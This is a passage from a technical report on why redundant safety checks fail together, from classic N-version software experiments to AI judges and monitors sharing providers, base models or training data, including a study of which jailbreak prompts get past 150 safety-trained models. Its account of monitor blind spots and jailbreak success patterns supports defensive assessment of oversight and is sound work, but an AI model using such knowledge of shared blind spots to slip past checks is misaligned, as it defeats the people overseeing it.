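The critics' main evidence was that their own results looked better. Of 82 faults that UCLA's teams removed from six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on this point. The UCLA figure counts identical faults, but the dispute was about failures on the same input, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that anyone at UCLA had tested those failures for independence.

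Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make the same error, because different wrong answers would reveal the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. The distinction between identical and different wrong answers doesn't arise for checks, because checks that miss the same violation always give the same wrong answer.

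Nobody had applied several development methods to one problem, which could have settled whether stricter methods help. Later work partly supports the critics. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a flight-control project by the University of Iowa and Rockwell in which teams followed a strict protocol for communicating with the coordinator. After the first of two acceptance tests, three programs voting together were on average about 13 times more reliable than one. Only two similar faults arose among the 12 programs, and neither appeared in more than two programs. Bishop attributes the lower number of common faults to better programs. However, the application had changed along with the method, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

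### Unrelated mistakes on the same inputs

Two programs can fail together even when their faults are different. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* examined 20 redundant programs and traced coincident failures to both conceptually related and unrelated errors. Bishop describes how unrelated errors caused coincident failures in NASA's experiment with 20 programs for an aircraft's motion sensors. One module in each program had to identify broken sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Two programs had different faults in this module, but both faults tended to show when a sensor's status changed, so both programs produced bursts of wrong answers at the same time. Many groups of three programs in this experiment masked every failure, but on average a group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single program.

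Bishop also explains a more general mechanism, error masking. In a program that raises an alarm if any of several conditions holds, an error in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. If that happens on a fraction q of inputs, and two programs have independent internal errors at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aq and bq, and their joint failure rate is abq. If the visible failures were independent, the joint rate would be abq². The actual rate is 1/q times that, even though the internal errors are independent.

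The launch problem has many such conditions, and Bishop calls it something of a worst case for this effect, which could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. This objection to Knight and Leveson is stronger than most of those they answered. Their conclusion still holds, but the tenfold excess of joint failures they found is a poor guide to how large the excess would be for other problems.

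Checks on AI systems probably behave in a similar way. A harmful plan that includes a weapon, a named target and a question about avoiding the police gives a check three signs to detect. If a plan contains only one of these signs, any check that overlooks it misses the plan. Even if two checks are unrelated, most of the violations each one misses could then be those with few signs.

### Difficulty and the Eckhardt–Lee model

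Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that programs written separately do not generally fail independently, even if their developers never communicate. Their model applies equally well to checks. For each violation x, let θ(x) be the share of all the checks developers might build for a given policy that would miss x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes θ(x) as the difficulty of a case and treats its variation between cases as central to the model.

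Now pick two of these checks at random, with neither choice affecting the other. On a particular violation x, each misses with probability θ(x), so both miss with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all violations, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and therefore

J = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the estimate from multiplying the miss rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Even checks that rarely miss fail together more often than that estimate if their misses concentrate on a few hard cases.

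Suppose θ is 0.001 on 90% of violations and 0.1 on the other 10%. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. If misses were independent, two checks would both miss 0.0109² = 0.00012 of violations. The actual joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010, which is 8.4 times higher, because a miss by the first check is a strong sign that the case is hard. Hard cases make up 10% of violations but 92% of the first check's misses, and the second check misses one in ten hard cases.

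A third check from the same population cuts the joint miss rate by another factor of ten. If the checks failed independently, it would cut the rate by a factor of 92. The reduction is smaller because nearly all the violations that get past the first two checks are hard ones, and each new check still misses a tenth of those. Eckhardt and Lee give a comparable example with majority voting. For one plausible distribution of difficulty, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, but it would take only five if the programs failed independently.

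The model has two limits that matter to an assessor. It gives the average over all the pairs one might have picked, so a particular pair can do much better or worse, as programs 8, 20 and 24 did. It also defines a case's difficulty relative to a population of programmers, so θ(x) is the same whether a case is hard because the problem is intrinsically subtle or because everyone in the population learned the same incomplete geometry. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how θ varies in practice and chose their distributions for illustration.

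### Deliberately different methods

If difficulty depends on who builds a check and how, then a different method may find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model in this direction. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a check built by method A misses case x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. The chance that both miss it is θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over cases gives

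J = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative, which happens when the cases that are harder than average for method A tend to be easier than average for method B. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, also concluded that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence, for redundant systems more generally.

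The table continues the example. Each method has a miss rate of 0.1 on its own hard cases, which make up 10% of violations, and 0.001 on the rest. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard cases changes.

| Violations hard for both methods | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.100% | 8.4 times as high |
| 5% | 0.051% | 4.3 times as high |
| 1% (overlap by chance) | 0.012% | the same |
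| 0% | 0.002% | about a sixth |

Each check misses 1.09% of violations in every row. Using different methods can therefore change the joint miss rate almost fiftyfold, but only if the methods have different hard cases.

Bishop reports some negative correlations between faults in the PODS project, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. In the strongest cases, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so the two faults could never cause errors together. Checks can't benefit from this when they miss violations, because every miss is an error in the same direction. To avoid missing the same violations, they would have to differ in which ones are hard for them to detect.

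There is little evidence from working systems. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) knew of no reports that software faults had caused a catastrophe in safety-critical systems that use diverse programs, and thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had helped. They also found too little published data to say how much it had helped, or whether the same money would have achieved more if spent differently.

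### One policy behind two checks

Neither model assumes that the specification is right. On violations that a policy leaves out, such as the database lockout described earlier, θ is close to 1 whoever the authors are. The same is true for two model judges that share a prompt, a scoring rubric or a policy text, even if different companies trained the judges.

Suppose two judges share a rubric that omits one kind of violation, which makes up 2% of all violations. Each judge misses every violation of that kind and, independently, about 8.2% of the others, for a total of 10%. Both judges miss the same violation in 2.7% of cases, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. Adding a third judge with the same rubric lowers the share that every judge misses to 2.1%, and adding more judges cannot lower it below 2%.

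Ambiguity has a less predictable effect than omission, because readers may resolve it differently. In PODS, omissions and ambiguities in the requirements caused all the faults that remained when the teams compared their programs. Five of those faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two programs. Such disagreement is useful because, when a vague rubric splits two judges, someone can review the case and repair the rubric. Judges who apply a clear but wrong rubric agree, so nobody has a reason to review it.

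In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. They gave the 1986 specification to agents from five product families. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests and were run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent products.

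The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary. The specification is clear about this, so this is another fault caused by the difficulty of the problem. But Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways of comparing angles that give different results at limited precision. This ambiguity evidently remained even though Knight and Leveson had carefully revised the specification after an earlier project. They had judged that ambiguity caused none of their common faults.

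Evidence from code generation suggests that rewording a rubric will do little to stop two judges from failing together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems under three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Three-way votes among programs from the same style of prompt achieved 41% of the benefit they would have had if failures were independent, and votes that mixed styles achieved 44%. Every prompt contained the same problem statement, so the result can't show what happens when two people work separately to write rubrics from the same underlying aim.

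Having one person write both versions of a specification is a poor substitute for having two people write them separately. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, all by the same author, and call their independence "syntactic only".

### One group behind a check and its test

A team that writes a check often also writes the cases that test it. If the team doesn't think of some kind of violation, the check won't look for it and the test cases won't include it, so the check's reported miss rate will be too low. Knight and Leveson make the same point about software, where people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as programmers. In a later run of PODS, comparing programs exposed a fault shared by versions that everyone had considered perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused the fault.

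Testing can also increase the proportion of faults that come from a shared specification. Bishop cites a German experiment on reactor software in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. The tests had removed most of the programmers' individual errors but few of the specification faults. Two well-tested checks may likewise have low miss rates but still tend to miss the same faults.

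Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends this concern to software that AI systems write, protect and attack in tests. If b(x) is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) is the chance that the tester misses it, then the share of situations in which a flaw gets through is E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t), by the same algebra as in Littlewood and Miller's model. Ghanem argues that the covariance will be large if builder and tester come from the same model family, since a model is unlikely to flag a pattern that it treats as normal code.

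The argument combines measured results with conjectures, which Ghanem labels as such.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Programs that AI systems write separately fail together more often than independence predicts | Measured by Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues |
| Model judges favour text that they wrote themselves | Measured in earlier work that Ghanem cites |
| Builder, defender and tester from one model family all fail on the same flaws | Hypothesis, untested across the three roles |
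| Having different vendors says less about joint failure than measured overlap in data and models | Hypothesis |
| Reviewers share more of the machine's errors if they see its verdict first | Hypothesis with indirect support |

Ghanem proposes testing the central claim by dividing the rate at which the tester misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If a tester misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 could mean that the tester and builder share blind spots, or that this builder's flaws are harder to find. Giving both sets of flaws to an unrelated tester would help distinguish these explanations. If its ratio is also 3, difficulty is the more likely cause.

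According to the same article, organisational independence no longer implies statistical independence when organisations share a model. Under IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, reviewers should be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Two organisations can meet all three conditions while using the same model, which is a gap in the standard. But the link between the two kinds of independence was already weak when humans did all the work, as the results from the students in Virginia and California had shown.

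### What authorship tells an assessor

Using separate authors protects against individual slips, because a second author is unlikely to make the same slip in the same place. Knight and Leveson found that one student had forgotten to return a value from a function and others had used the wrong array index, and they classed both faults as uncorrelated. Separate authors provide much less protection against hard cases or a gap in the policy, which are the problems that tend to remain after thorough testing.

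None of the experiments with human programmers compared two programs by one person with programs by two people, so they don't show how much worse a shared team is. Nogueira and colleagues provide the nearest comparison, using models instead of people. Voting among three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the benefit it would have had if the programs failed independently, and voting among programs by different models achieved 44%.

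Separating teams can also make errors in a shared specification harder to catch. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps protect against errors in the requirements. An operator who forbids two teams to discuss a safety policy may likewise prevent one from warning the other about a gap in it. The coordinator can reduce this risk by collecting the teams' questions and sending corrections to both.

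If one team wrote both checks, or a check and its test, the assessor has good reason to expect coupling and to ask outsiders for new test cases. Separate teams justify lowering that expectation only modestly, and they don't justify any particular value of φ. Evidence that the teams wrote their own policies from the same underlying aim, or used methods with different known weaknesses, deserves more weight than a staff list with different names. Programs 8, 20 and 24 had different authors who had agreed not to talk to each other, yet program 20 failed every time program 8 did, while program 24 never failed with program 8.

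## Shared providers and shared base models

An operator who wants two AI checks to fail separately usually starts by buying them from different companies. Researchers have compared enough models' errors to estimate roughly how much this helps. Models from different companies still share far more errors than they would if they failed independently. Coming from the same company adds modestly to this overlap, and sharing a base model probably adds more.

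### What a common company or architecture adds

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a leaderboard for open models run by the company Hugging Face. The second is the HELM data on 71 models. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

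For the two leaderboards, the study measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For the résumés, it took the difference between each model's rating and the human rating, then correlated these differences between models. A regression then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models changes the result when the other features stay the same.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
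|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if models erred at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Different companies (and architectures, where known), average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Added by the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 |
| Added by the same architecture | +7.6 points | unknown | unknown |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

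In the résumé data, the effect of sharing a company is small enough to be due to chance. On Hugging Face, two models would choose the same wrong answer 54.0% of the time if they shared both company and architecture, and 39.8% of the time if they shared neither. About two thirds of the agreement above the random rate therefore occurs even without a shared company or architecture.

"Architecture" refers to the type of code that runs a model, so it is only a rough guide to the base model. Falcon3 and one of DeepSeek's models count as Llama models on this measure, although Meta did not train them. Conversely, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium counts as a Mistral model, while Phi-3-medium itself has its own category. Such errors mix pairs that share a base model with pairs that don't, so sharing a base model probably adds more than 7.6 points.

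The most surprising result is the accuracy effect, which is several times larger than the company effect on HELM. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging even when they look different. But their measure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, and accurate models have fewer of those. Two accurate models can therefore agree more often when both are wrong and still make fewer errors together.

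Kim and colleagues also report agreement as a share of the questions that at least one model got wrong. This measure is closer to what the operator of a stack needs, because it falls when the models fail on different questions. Coming from the same company adds 7.9 points to this measure on Hugging Face and 2.6 on HELM, while the accuracy effect shrinks to 2.2 points on Hugging Face and 8.0 on HELM.

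Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of what remains. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two good models both know the true answers to those questions. They will give the same answers and both be marked wrong. These questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of all questions, but 20% for a model marked wrong on 10%.

It can also matter whether a check comes from the same company as the model it inspects. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overrating tended to be greater for models from the judge's own company.

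Their simulation of a job market comes closer to counting joint misses. Each firm uses a language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviews the top quarter. An applicant whom no firm interviews is like a violation that every check misses. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and leave out the other 75%. When the firms used different models from one company, somewhat more applicants got no interview than when the firms could use any company's models, but this difference was small compared with the effect of using a single model. Some of the 20% were rightly left out because they were unsuitable for the job.

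### Panels that draw on many companies

The nine judges in Kohli's panel come from seven companies, with OpenAI and Meta supplying two each, so only two of the 36 possible pairs of judges share a company. This makes the panel a good test of how much coupling remains when an operator spreads the work across many companies. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

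The average φ across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Even if both same-company pairs had a φ of 0.60, the other 34 would still average 0.38. The nine-judge panel had 2.2 effective votes on the first 1,000 items, and 2.4 and 2.5 on two more sets of 1,000. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

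Kohli's figures for human annotators on the three sets are much higher, at 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes. The comparison favors the humans because their majority defines the right answer. When most annotators make the same mistake, it counts as correct and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

Kohli also tested whether difficult items explain the coupling. The panel was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points less often than in a simulation with independent judges. Kohli then grouped the items by how much the annotators disagreed, and gave each simulated judge a separate error rate for each group. Difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. This rules out difficulty for people as the main cause, but not difficulty for language models, since an item that people find easy could be hard for models from every company.

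The 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* consists of seven models, each from a different company, run under three prompts. The average φ was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. *SynthAVE* calls 0.53 the correlation within model families, but each family has only one model, so the figure applies to an operator who reuses a model with a new prompt. For two different models from one company, φ would probably be between 0.34 and 0.53.

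Judges in this panel were wrong 12% of the time on average. For two judges with that error rate, the joint-miss formula gives a 7.0% chance that both are wrong if they are one model under two prompts, 5.0% if they are different models and 1.4% if they are independent. Changing the model therefore removes a little over a third of the excess over independence. Changing the model also helped when the judges voted. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

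### Lower correlation with almost as many joint errors

Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models from five families to test whether pairing models from different families makes it less likely that both accept the same false claim, their equivalent of a joint miss. For this comparison, they fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of asking the models for verdicts in words.

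With mass-mean probes, which compare a model's average activity on true and false claims, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

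The selection of available models partly explains this. Two families had only one model each, so these two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families. The table splits the result into the two terms of the joint-miss formula.

| | Mass-mean, same family | Mass-mean, different families | Logistic, same family | Logistic, different families |
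|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Product of the error rates | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Both accept the false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Switching model families can reduce only the part of the joint error rate that comes from correlation, about half of the total here. The mass-mean probes were wrong about 21% of the time, and at that rate the formula multiplies φ by 0.17. Lowering φ by 0.07 therefore reduces the joint error rate by only about 1.1 percentage points, and the slightly higher error rates of the cross-family pairs offset some of that. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

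The result should differ for checks that rarely miss, because correlation then accounts for most of the joint miss rate. Suppose changing the model family lowers the correlation φ from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checks that each miss 10% of violations, the joint miss rate falls by about a fifth, from 4.2% to 3.3%. For two that each miss 1%, it falls by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%.

A better check from the same family can achieve as much. In the 10% example, suppose the operator keeps a second check with a φ of 0.36 but improves it until it misses 6.6% of violations. The joint miss rate is then also 3.3%.

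### Errors that models from every company make

Models from different companies can also be wrong in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that people can't look up, and measured the errors in powers of ten. On their main set of 529 questions, all 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, so swapping one of these models for another would not remove that bias.

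The study averaged each model's errors on each question over many attempts, then correlated these averages between models. The correlation was 0.833 for models from the same family and 0.825 for models from different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflate both correlations. With methods that limit their influence, the overall correlation is about 0.65. Errors were somewhat more correlated between models of the same generation (0.871) than between other pairs (0.824). This was one of many exploratory comparisons, but it fits the idea that similar training matters more than a shared brand name.

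Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates of five models with similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than when they averaged each model only with copies of itself. But none of 4,928 mixtures significantly outperformed a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. In the five-model mixtures, the team's error tracked its members' average accuracy almost perfectly and was barely related to how strongly their errors correlated.

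Wrong answers in the key were only a minor cause of the models' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of more than 30. They could check the answers to four of these, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 questions reduced the average shared error by only about 5%. Other possible causes are questions that are hard for every model and companies training on similar text. The study used fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and it tested estimating quantities, which is quite different from spotting violations.

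*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) similarly found that in groups of AI monitors, the monitors' skill mattered, but drawing them from different lineages did not measurably help.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons use the words "same" and "family" for very different relationships.

| What the pair shares | What the researchers measured | Shared | Not shared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
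| The model, but not the prompt | Correlation between errors | 0.53 | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| The model and the prompt | Correlation between errors in single estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Type of code | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 47% | 40% | Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face |
| Company | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 46% | 40% | Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face |
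| Company | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 62% | 60% | Kim and colleagues, HELM |
| Model family | Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes |
| Model family | Correlation between average errors | 0.83 | 0.83 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |

The gap is widest where the two judges are the same model, and narrower or absent where they share only a company or a model family name. The table uses several units, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

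Another difference is that Kim and colleagues' main measure concerns which wrong answer two models choose, while φ concerns how often they are wrong on the same item. Only the number of joint errors matters for checks. Two models could be wrong together no more often than chance predicts, yet choose the same wrong option whenever they are. Sharing a provider could easily affect which wrong answer the models choose more than how often they are wrong together, for example if the provider trained both on the same mistaken fact.

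Accuracy affects the comparisons too. The judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on roughly a third of the items, compared with an eighth in *SynthAVE*, and weak and strong models may fail on different kinds of item. Differences in accuracy can also look like an effect of model family, as they did in Gorbett and colleagues' first comparison. Analysts who ignore accuracy may attribute a change in results to using a second company when it came from using a better or worse model.

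Some results also look more certain than they are. The 349 models on Hugging Face form 60,726 pairs, and each model belongs to 348 of them, so one unusual model can shift hundreds of data points. An ordinary significance test treats every pair as independent, which makes the margin of error too small. Gorbett and colleagues avoided this by shuffling family labels among models rather than pairs, so that all of a model's pairs changed together. Kim and colleagues used pairs as the observations in their regressions. Their company effect on Hugging Face is so large relative to its margin of error that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the 2.2-point effect on HELM, which comes from only 71 models, is less certain.

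### What an assessor can infer from the provider

If two checks come from the same provider, the assessor should find out whether they use the same base model. If both checks are the same model with different prompts, the 0.53 from *SynthAVE* is a reasonable starting value for φ. If the provider can show that it trained the two base models separately, the starting value should be only a little higher than the one used for checks from different companies.

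Using different providers does not justify assuming a φ of zero. The average correlations between models from different companies or families were 0.26 and 0.35 for Gorbett and colleagues' probes, 0.34 in *SynthAVE* and at least 0.38 in Kohli's panel. If two checks each miss 10% of violations, φ values from 0.26 to 0.38 give a joint miss rate between 3.3% and 4.4%. The rate would be 5.8% for one model under two prompts and 1% for independent checks. An assessor who learns that two checks have different providers should therefore lower the estimated joint miss rate from about 6% to about 4%.

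The near-identical answers from Google's and Writer's models on HELM are a reminder that two providers may be selling the same base model.

These starting values come from tasks such as comparing sentences and checking product descriptions, and those from Kohli's panel and *SynthAVE* cover every kind of error, not just misses. Any particular pair may also be far from the average, since values in Kohli's panel range from 0.16 to 0.60. Knowing the provider can help in choosing a range of values to try, but not in distinguishing a good pair from a bad one within that range.

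A second provider protects more reliably against failures that affect all of one company's products. If one company has an outage, withdraws a model or changes it without notice, the other company's check keeps working, unless it depends on the same model or data centres. That is a good reason to pay for a second provider even if both checks have the same blind spots.

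## Shared training data

Checks from different companies may have the same blind spots because they learned from the same text. But "shared training data" can mean three things. Two checks may share pretraining data, the large collections of mostly web text from which base models learn language. They may share safety data or other task-specific data, such as requests that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Or they may be built on the same base model, in which case they also share the effects of chance in its training run. In small models, at least, chance in training affects which cases a model fails on much more than the choice of pretraining data does.

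### The component-sharing hypothesis

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were concerned about job applicants rejected by every employer because the employers all use similar software. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common components, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the product of the systems' failure rates. For two checks this is J / (p₁p₂), which equals 1 if the checks fail independently and 4 in the running example.

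One study tested the effect of sharing training data, using records about people. One dataset held 1,000 German credit contracts, and one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad while another predicted whether it exceeded a certain amount. A second dataset came from the US census, with separate models for employment, income and health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same source.

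Models trained on the same sample usually had more joint failures than models trained on separate samples, although the error rates in the two set-ups were almost identical. Testing each model alone would therefore have missed the difference. The difference shrank as the samples grew, as one would expect, because separate samples from one source differ only in their quirks, and large samples have fewer of these. The experiment measures the effect of learning the same quirks, but not the effect of a bias that runs through the whole source, since both set-ups contained it.

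The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of web images and text, and others were trained on the celebrity photographs alone. Under the hypothesis, the classifiers without a common base model should have had fewer joint failures, but they had the most. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these classifiers learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader pretraining helped the others avoid doing so.

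Joint failures also depended on how developers adapted the base model. Classifiers that left CLIP unchanged and used only its output had more joint failures than classifiers that retrained all of it, as hypothesized. Tests with RoBERTa, a language model, showed the same pattern. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as many joint failures as full retraining, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how often classifiers fail together.

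Later work sometimes overstates these results. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for example, cites them as evidence that sharing either a base model or training data makes it more likely that every system excludes the same person. The experiments support this fairly well for small shared samples, but not consistently for shared base models.

### An experiment with 150 language models

Models built on the same base model also share its pretraining data, so separating the effects of the two requires several base models trained on the same data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of such models, each with one billion parameters. The collection covers 25 data recipes, which differ in their text sources, filtering and handling of duplicates. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different random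 seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

The researchers collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A guard classifier, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave each model a failure rate on each prompt, and the researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 samples. The experiment measured the models' own refusals, not their ability to check another system. But a failure to refuse resembles a miss by a check, so the results are relevant to any check that a developer makes by fine-tuning a language model.

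| What two models share | Correlation of failure rates | When the first reliably fails on a prompt, how often the second does too | Approximate φ for reliable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.68 |
| The same data recipe, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.47 |

In the table, a reliable failure means that at least 90% of the model's responses were not refusals. The last column converts the results to φ, the measure used for checks. For two checks with the same miss rate p and a conditional miss rate c, φ equals (c − p)/(1 − p). Here p is about 22%, the share of prompts on which each model reliably failed, calculated from the published rates. The φ values are lower than the correlations of failure rates partly because, with 20 samples, chance can put a model on either side of the 90% threshold.

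Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation of failure rates by 0.173, while sharing only a data recipe raised it by 0.032. The order in the table was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and data order identical, but tiny differences in how the processors carried out the calculations still made the runs diverge. Models from these repeats correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. Two developers who train on the same data with the same code may therefore end up with noticeably less similar blind spots than two who download the same finished model, whose blind spots are nearly identical at the start.

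A model's failures were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Comparing each model's failure rates with those of one model from every run identified the right run all 75 times. Fifty random prompts were enough to identify it 98% of the time. The same method identified the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models. An assessor could add this comparison to the tests of model origin described earlier, but the models being matched differed only in the order of their safety examples. Fine-tuning them for different purposes might make the match less reliable.

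The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance in overall failure rates (interval 12% to 70%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. When a second guard classifier judged the responses, however, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. If the first figures are right, changing the pretraining data mostly changes a check's miss rate, p, and has little effect on φ.

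### Why models with different data still failed together

The most puzzling result in the experiment is the high correlation, 0.779, between models that share neither a run nor a data recipe. This is partly because some prompts are hard for every model. Of the 3,212 prompts, 151 got past each of the twelve models made from the main recipe at least 90% of the time, and another 215 got past each of them at most 10% of the time.

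Some prompts combine parts that recur across the set, so Chang and colleagues could estimate how hard each part was for each model and subtract that difficulty. After the subtraction, the correlation was about 0.95 for models from the same run, 0.42 for separate runs on the same data and 0.37 for different recipes. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of drop. Removing difficulty did not make the data recipe look much more important.

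Several recipes are also filtered versions or blends of the same few web collections, so two models with different recipes may have trained on much of the same text. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if two developers used completely different sources. Some evidence comes from a recipe that kept only the top 3% of a collection, as ranked by a quality filter. Its models correlated at just 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, changing the data lowered the correlation by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.179 from changing the run.

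Research on image models also suggests that larger differences in data matter. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a new random start to a different dataset. The more the training differed, the more the models made mistakes on different images. This result need not conflict with the 150-model experiment, because two image datasets may have less in common than two filtered collections of web text.

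All the models in the main comparison also had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public datasets for one recipe, and the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178. The gap is therefore probably not specific to one safety dataset. But both models in each comparison still had the same safety data, so the result doesn't show how much this data contributed to their coupling.

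Model size is a more serious limit, since one billion parameters is far fewer than leading models have. The gap was somewhat larger in models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but three such small sizes are not enough to extrapolate from. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a correction based on human labels lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. The main pattern held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, although the interval for the gap was wide, from 0.04 to 0.29.

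### Learned cues

Two checks could fail together if both learn to rely on the same cue from their safety data. A cue is a feature that often accompanies harm in the training examples but isn't what makes a request harmful. Checks that rely on the same cue will all miss harmful requests that lack it.

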